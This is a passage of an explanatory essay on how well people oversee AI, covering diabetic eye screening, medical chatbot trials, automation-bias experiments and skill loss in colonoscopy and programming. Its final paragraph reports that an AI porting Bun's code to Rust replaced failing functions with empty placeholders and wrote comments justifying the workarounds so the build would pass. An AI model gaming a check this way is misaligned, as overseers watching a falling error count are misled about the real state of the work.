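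Autor thinks AI is most useful to people who have enough training to cope when something unexpected happens. He does not claim that it will let untrained people do high-stakes work. As an example, he imagines replacing his old fuse box by following a YouTube video and finding that his wiring differs from the wiring shown. An electrician could adapt, but Autor would risk a shock or a fire.

A small trial with medical students fits this view. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it were right. These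 scores don't distinguish students who weighed the model's suggestion from those who copied it, and copying works as well only when the model is right.

IDx-DR's operator needs less training than Autor thinks necessary because the operator makes no medical decisions. A nurse practitioner with an AI adviser has to judge its advice, so she needs medical training and time to apply that training. The eye clinic's employee needs neither, as long as someone else has made sure the system works.

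### Who does the checking instead?

Before IDx-DR entered routine use, a trial tested it with novice photographers in real clinics. Its sensitivity was about 87%, compared with 97% for an almost identical version tested on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selective group of patients. An adopter who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100, but it would have missed about 13.

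Even a good trial provides little evidence about rare cases. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but a system that misses one such case in six would have about a 5% chance of flagging all 16. The trial also used one type of camera and one fixed version of the software. It excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its results do not apply to patients who come in because of those symptoms.

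The image-quality test does work that would otherwise need a trained photographer. It can reject a blurred picture, but it cannot detect that the operator has attached the picture to the wrong patient's record. It also rejects pictures of some patients more often than others. Clouding of the lens, common in older people, was much more frequent among participants without usable results. If a clinic tells such patients to try again next year instead of referring them, it leaves people unscreened who are just as likely to have retinopathy as everyone else.

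A fixed referral rule saves the operator from having to interpret a borderline result. It also means that a specialist examines every patient who tests positive before treating anything. Nobody checks the negative results, so the system's misses (13%) can lead to loss of sight, a more serious harm than the lost time and worry caused by its false alarms (9%). The check on positive results also depends on specialists keeping their skill, which is not certain, given that endoscopists did worse without AI after getting used to it.

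The FDA agreed on the trial's targets with the company in advance and restricted the system to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It can refuse a system that fails its trial, but it is less able to see what thousands of clinics do afterward, such as whether they use the system on patients it was not authorized for. The FAA had a similar problem when its approval of the 737 MAX depended on what Boeing told it.

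The manufacturer of IDx-DR also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The company that can improve the software therefore pays for more of the software's mistakes. But it pays only if someone discovers the mistake and can prove it. A patient who loses her sight years later would need to show that an old photograph contained signs the software should have found, and she may never think to ask for the photograph.

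An expert who works with the system can also notice problems that nobody predicted. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on detecting signs of retinopathy, points out that autonomous screening is faster and more accessible but removes continual feedback from clinicians. A radiologist who sees the same false alarm every morning will complain, as the analysts in Somalia did about Maven, but an operator with four hours of training cannot tell that the alarm is false. This is a problem for laws that require a competent person to oversee the system, and it makes audits of routine results more important.

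### Why people with a good chatbot did badly

A medical chatbot appears to need even less skill than IDx-DR, since users only have to type a question. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 members of the British public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 9, 2026). They collected the data between August and October 2024 using the language models GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta and Command R+ from Cohere.

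Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios and had to choose a response and name the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the three models or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

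| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose a response about as well as the people with chatbots and was better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. On their own, the models were much better at diagnosis than at deciding what to do, the decision that matters most to someone at home, so even someone who used them perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place for help.

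The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so in about a quarter of the cases they could have solved, they never gave the user a relevant condition to consider. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

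The remaining loss came after a model had mentioned a correct condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users gave an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random, and one user explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

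Using the chatbot required two medical skills, which was not obvious from its text box. Users had to know which symptoms to mention, a skill doctors learn as history-taking, and to recognize the right answer among several plausible ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. A doctor usually gets that history by asking questions, while these chatbots left much of that work to the patient. IDx-DR also depends on the operator's input, but it rejects a bad photograph and prompts the operator to take another.

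The participants were paid £2.25 to play patients. Someone who was ill and frightened might describe symptoms more carefully, or might be too upset to do so. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well. A chatbot might have a larger advantage with rare diseases, as it did for the medical students.

Tests without human users would not have revealed the problem. The models usually scored above the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have overestimated the chatbot's usefulness and would not have known which scenarios were dangerous.

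### Newer chatbots

The three models are now old, and better ones might prompt users for information they don't think to give. Later studies cover parts of the problem, but few have repeated the test with the public.

Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 evaluation of 21 models. The models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, and newer models generally did better than older ones. They were much worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider early on, when information is incomplete. Most people asking a chatbot about a new symptom are at that early stage. The researchers had switched off web search and extended reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

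*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested whether a model could take a patient's history itself. GPT-4o and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly and averaged about seven exchanges, while GPT-4o diagnosed 28% correctly and averaged nearly twelve. This suggests that information was missing in the Oxford study partly because the model did not elicit it. But GPT-4o was more than two years old when the paper appeared, and a simulated patient may be easier to question than a real one.

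OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave it 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the details to produce 960 responses. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. No members of the public took part, so these mistakes came from the system and not from a user's poor description.

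What users tell the AI could still make its advice worse. In borderline cases, adding that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor made the advice much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7), and most changes were toward less urgent care. A doctor would learn to discount a relative's reassurance, but a patient would have to know that mentioning it could change the answer.

A much larger test with the public has finished in China, but its results do not appear to be available yet. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered the randomized trial as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared a language model with an ordinary internet search and had 6,360 participants.

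## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' skill matter more. She was writing about conventional computer control in industries such as power generation. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who takes over only when something has gone wrong. Fixing the problem usually requires non-routine actions and more skill than normal running does. By then the operator is out of practice, because the machine has been doing the easy work that used to maintain those skills.

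Many operators of that period had run their plants by hand before the computers arrived. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on those skills, which the next generation of operators would not have. She did not think classroom theory could replace hands-on experience, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only if they use it and see the results. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The US Army instead invested less in training operators for its automated Patriot missile system.

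Bainbridge also doubted that an unskilled person could watch the machine and call for help. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The watcher also needs to know what correct behavior looks like, which is difficult if the right readings change as the process goes on. And if a company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the watcher can't use that judgment to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept, so Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task".

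Her paper is mostly argument and contains few measurements. Later experiments are relevant to two possible remedies. A machine that fails more often might keep its operators alert, and operators who know more might catch more of its errors.

### Does a less reliable machine keep people alert?

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary published by the US Army War College, relays an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. They argue that systems that fail more often are typically safer because they prompt people to pay attention. If so, an organization that chooses a less accurate system regains some of the lost accuracy through better checking.

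In the classic experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others.

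*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be the first part of this work, with 24 adults. Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, each shown by a pointer drifting away from the middle of a gauge. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at the high setting and 9 (56.25%) at the low setting. People whose routine alternated between the settings soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of people with a constant routine stayed low.

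Among the people with constant reliability, however, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Those whose routine missed 7 malfunctions in every 16 were no more watchful than those whose routine missed 2, which surprised the researchers. Changes in reliability were what kept people alert. With only about six people at each constant level, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two levels.

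Over two blocks, the alternating routine caught 23 of 32 malfunctions on its own. A person who caught 80% of the other nine would bring the total for person and machine to about 30. The constant high setting caught 28 on its own, so its operator had to find only two of the remaining four to match that total. Most of the alert person's effort therefore went into work that the better machine would have done. The alternating group still had a higher combined score, most clearly in the last 20 minutes, when the researchers switched the routine off without warning.

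Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. An employer who wants better checking might therefore gain more by taking away the checker's other duties than by buying a less reliable machine. But an employer who bought the machine to save labor probably gave the checker those duties on purpose.

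These experiments measured attention and hardly tested skill at checking, because anyone can see that a pointer has moved. In a research review titled *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that people also follow wrong advice when they have only one task, typically a diagnosis, and the advice is hard to verify. Taking away a doctor's other duties would presumably help less than it helped the people watching gauges.

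Lyell and Coiera suspect that the underlying cause of automation bias is cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands. The evidence conflicts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions led to more automation bias errors, although the researchers had expected both to. Lyell and Coiera also warn that studies report automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group.

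The review's best-known finding is that people make more such errors with automation that is constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. These two kinds of automation differ in both constancy and accuracy, and when the 1992 experiment separated the two factors, only constancy mattered. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is therefore wrong to infer from the finding that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

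### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested how an AI's accuracy affects people doing their normal job. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, at an average of about $40 an hour, to review 44 applications each for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which choices were correct. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

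Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was always right. The 75% and 85% systems were real prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practice with feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

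| Help the recruiter had | AI's own accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than anyone else. This is good evidence that people make less effort when they believe the machine is better. The evidence that they also make worse decisions is weak. The gap between 75% and 74% is well within chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions depends on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a 10-point scale. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this measure, a borderline statistically significant difference.

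Collins (2024), in the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, points to a much larger gap between the better AI, which was right 85% of the time on its own, and the recruiters who used it, who were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters inattentive enough to accept all its answers would have done better. The pattern is even clearer with the perfect AI, whose users had read that it was almost never wrong but still overruled it in 15% of cases. On these numbers, algorithm aversion reduced accuracy more than inattention did.

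The published averages also give a rough count of the mistakes recruiters corrected and introduced by overruling the AI. Out of 100 applications, the weaker AI got 25 wrong. Its users overruled it 47 times, correcting about 24 mistakes and introducing about 23. The better AI got 15 wrong, and its users overruled it 26 times, correcting about 8 mistakes and introducing about 18. Correcting 24 out of 25 mistakes seems implausibly good for people who got 28 in 100 applications wrong when working alone, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But alert recruiters evidently rejected a lot of correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

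Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in effort. He notes that the groups' instructions differed in several ways. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". A company might be able to keep its staff attentive by describing a good AI more modestly, without making it worse.

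Dell'Acqua would remove people entirely from simple prediction tasks like this one, and the results support this for the applications in the experiment. He would still keep recruiters involved because applicants can tune their résumés to get past screening software. The experiment included no such applicants, so it did not test whether recruiters would catch them.

### When effort does not produce the right answer

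Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the AI's signal and works out the probability $P$ that a candidate is good. He can then follow the AI at no cost, or pay a cost $C$ in effort to investigate the candidate and learn the truth. Following the AI gives him a chance of being right equal to $P$ or $1-P$, whichever is larger. Investigating is worth $1-C$. He therefore investigates only if

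$$C \le P \le 1-C$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.1. If the AI is never more than 85% sure about anyone, the recruiter investigates every candidate and is always right. If a better AI is 95% sure about everyone, he never investigates and is wrong in 5% of cases. The employer gets worse decisions with the better AI, even though the recruiter, much like the workers in Huang and colleagues' model, is behaving sensibly.

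The result depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua chose it to keep the mathematics simple, and he expects the same tension to exist if effort only improves accuracy. That is true for a skilled checker, but his recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so an AI that made them work harder mainly made them rely more on their own judgment, which was less accurate than the better AI. His theorem that algorithm aversion improves decisions depends on the same assumption. In the model, a recruiter who distrusts the AI investigates more and is always right, but the real recruiters often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

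The problem is worse for novices. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 25 wrong. A novice knows it is unreliable but cannot tell a good reading from a bad one, so she rejects half of the readings at random and replaces them with guesses that are right half the time. About 38 of the 50 readings she accepts are correct, and so are 25 of her guesses. That makes about 63 correct answers, compared with 75 if she had accepted every reading.

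Her doubts become useful if she can pass the 50 rejected scans to a specialist. If the specialist is always right, the number of correct results rises to about 88. But the specialist then reads half of all the scans, and the remaining 12 or 13 mistakes are among the scans she accepted.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues make a similar distinction in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They say an overseer needs self-control and "epistemic access", as well as the power to intervene and the right intentions. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention, which a dull enough job can make impossible. Epistemic access means knowing that something is going wrong and which action would fix it. A machine that often fails may help the overseer pay attention, but it gives her little of this knowledge unless she also finds out which outputs were wrong and why.

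Bainbridge rejected the idea of making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Many organizations hope to improve oversight by teaching their staff about AI. A person can understand how AI systems work and where they tend to fail without being skilled at the task itself, such as reading X-rays, or the reverse. Either kind of knowledge might help them catch errors.

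In 2022 Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shapes of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the study measured how people respond to the label "AI" rather than how they work with a real system.

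Knowing more about AI did not steadily reduce automation bias. In their later paper with Samotin, Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who learn a little about a subject become overconfident until they learn more. If the same happens with training, a short introductory course on AI could make staff rely on it too much. But the study did not train anyone. It compared people who already differed in their background, and four-fifths of the weight in the measure of background went to familiarity and experience, such as having read about AI or used it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions that tested actual knowledge.

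In the follow-up, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers after advice less often than the civilians did. The rates were 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the study's summary statistics, and 6.5% and 11.6% in its comparison of conditions. The paper does not explain why the two sets of figures differ, but in both the cadets switched roughly 40% less often.

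Neither group reacted much to whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The cadets did respond to how well tested the source was said to be, switching in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to testing is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues regard it as a sign of well-founded trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A cadet who responds to such descriptions is also easier to mislead with a false one, such as a company's exaggerated account of how well it has tested its product.

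To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier pictures, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice:

| AI advice on the easier pictures | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

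These percentages are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. In trials with wrong advice, the study estimates that civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The real difference may be larger, because people can be talked out of a right answer only if they started with one, and the cadets probably started with one more often.

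Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but their counts do not support this. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The table counts 516, so it must include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. About half of the 516, or 258, would have had correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted 229 of those as rejections. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, and at that rate correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times.

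In most of the supposed rejections, therefore, the cadet was probably already right and had no reason to change the answer. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but the problem seems larger than it acknowledges. The study provides reasonable evidence that cadets follow bad advice less often, but very little evidence about algorithm aversion.

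### What made the cadets different?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI background. They were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues think this education may have helped but say they cannot prove it.

Their analysis gives little support to that explanation. After accounting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, cadets still had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice. None of the other factors made a significant difference. If knowing about AI protected people, those who knew more should have made fewer such errors within each group, but the study did not detect that. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as military training, the habit of making decisions under pressure, or the qualities that got them into West Point.

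The cadets were also much better at the task. Civilians got 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the behaviour labelled automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but each person had only five practice pictures, too few to measure skill well.

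ChatGPT came out during the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognizing aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But people's willingness to follow a machine could have changed a lot in that time, in either direction. The cadets were also volunteers, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

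The easier task required participants only to compare a picture with a guide. Patriot crews had to interpret a symbol on a radar screen, with no picture of the aircraft and much more at stake. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers, so the experiment also couldn't measure how often people miss a problem because the machine raises no alarm. A cadet who does well on this test has shown he can stick to an answer he could verify.

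### Does knowing the subject help?

The mammogram experiment described in the opening section gives clearer evidence that subject knowledge helps, although even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong.

Doctors have the same difficulty with older software. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received drugs they did not need in 10% of cases. Clinicians can check an electrocardiogram by reading it, so many of them had the skill to catch the error but either did not use it or used it badly.

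In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who said they had considerable experience in recruiting improved their accuracy by about 3 percentage points with the weaker AI, while less experienced recruiters hardly improved. With the perfect AI, the less experienced gained 17 points and the more experienced only 11, because experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgment. These subgroups were small, so the differences are uncertain.

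Dell'Acqua concludes that experts add more when they overrule an imperfect AI. That seems plausible, but his experienced recruiters were only about 3 points more accurate than the others when working without AI. Years of recruiting may not teach much about guessing a stranger's mathematics score from a résumé. An employer choosing people to check an AI needs to know how well they do the particular task without it, and a long career in the field may be a poor guide to that.

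Language models make checking harder in one respect, because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when an advanced language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. Their medical training did not fully protect them, but the trial included only physicians, so it cannot show how much worse people without that training would have done. The closest comparison is the study by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than chance, but the cases and the task were different.

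People might still manage if they knew when to ask for help. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues that casts doubt on whether they do. Clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI they felt more confident and found the work less tiring, even on cases where it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases their confidence rose without good reason. A hospital that asks clinicians to refer cases they are unsure about would therefore miss some where the AI had misled them.

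The same article reports that automation bias is worst with ambiguous or rare conditions, under time pressure, and when the software makes accepting its answer the default. A hospital can address the last of these by choosing software that makes doctors record their own diagnosis first or give a reason for agreeing. This should help people who know enough to form an independent opinion, but it is unproven even for them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the methods researchers had tried by then, including ones meant to get clinicians to verify the software's advice, had little success.

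## Skill loss in colonoscopy and programming

Experiments on catching machine errors mostly test people in short sessions, at their current skill level. But an organization may use AI for years. If its experts lose skill in that time, or its juniors never gain any, it will be less able to check the system or go back to working without it.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

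Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers were taking part in a randomized trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers see how doctors who now used AI regularly performed without it.

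The study compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 colonoscopies with AI available. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

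In the main comparison, which covers the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred when they worked without it.

The rate with AI on should also worry an adopter. A hospital that ran a trial after adoption would compare 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and conclude that the software helped, even though it would see no improvement over its rate before adoption. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to it.

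### Why did detection fall?

The researchers could not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than AI may have changed between the two. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

One likely explanation for the lower detection rate is a change in the mix of patients. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. They also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. After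 the researchers adjusted for sex, age group and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come in, so they could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy.

The rate with AI on was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or because doctors lost skill and the software only partly made up for it.

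The fall was very uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The drop among the men could easily be due to chance. The women's high starting rate may have been partly luck. If so, it would have fallen somewhat even without AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centers that started with the highest rates.

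Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years of experience and still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so they had little time to forget how. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. An earlier experiment cited in the study found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. A habit of waiting for the software would be closer to the short-term lapses of attention in the monitoring experiments, and a hospital might be able to correct it faster than a loss of skill.

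In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favorable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding what to do about a growth. The study did not measure those tasks. The number of advanced adenomas found, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, which is consistent with the idea. However, the doctors found so few that a drop of almost half could have gone undetected.

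The letter recommends that doctors regularly practice with the AI off, and that their performance be measured separately with and without it. The measurements seem worthwhile, but the practice may not be enough, because the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days and their detection rate fell anyway. Practice with feedback on missed growths might work better.

In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. One of them, Yuichi Mori, still said in June 2026 that more studies were needed, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites some evidence from cancer care, a year-long study in which specialists' judgment gradually declined after AI had first made them more productive.

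### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

The Polish doctors had mastered their skill long before AI arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn a skill when AI can do the work for them. According to Anthropic, the AI company where they did the research, the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had programmed in Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

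The participants had 35 minutes to write two pieces of code with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code whenever they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known was coming.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67% (about 65% in Anthropic's chart). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

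The results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
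| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without it and took no longer. An employer might therefore be able to give juniors AI without losing much of their training. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen the better methods.

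Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, notes that the highest score came from only two people. It also objects that the quiz had no questions on writing code and that the study measured what people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial. The lack of writing questions matters less here, because someone who checks AI's code mainly needs to read it and find the errors. The short task is a bigger limitation, since the gap might grow or disappear over a year on the job.

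*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just submitted. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

With the agent, students who knew little web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, so an employer who looked only at the finished websites could not have told the two groups apart. But the students who knew little did worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. The agent had nearly eliminated the difference in operating skill but left a difference in checking skill.

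Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code least. But when everyone had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did about as well as the others, because they started from better code. They did worse only when compared with people whose first version had been equally good.

Tests without AI may show which programmers have developed their own skills. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site between 2018 and 2025 and linked them to entrants in contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results suggest that such contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing.

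### Jarred Sumner's port of Bun

An expert who hands over the coding can still keep control of the result. Jarred Sumner himself wrote the first version of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI translated 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At list prices, the AI cost around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its models, so he had an interest in presenting the project as a success.

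Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the AI how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of the AI worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another corrected it. He read a lot of the code, but not all. He mainly watched whether the process was working and changed the instructions when it went wrong.

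Sumner asked the AI to get the code to compile, meaning to pass Rust's automatic checks and become a working program. The AI began putting empty placeholders in place of the functions that failed, and added long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner found the comments suspicious and told the reviewing copies of the AI to reject any code that needed one. Someone who could not read code would have seen the error count fall and might have thought the project was going well.

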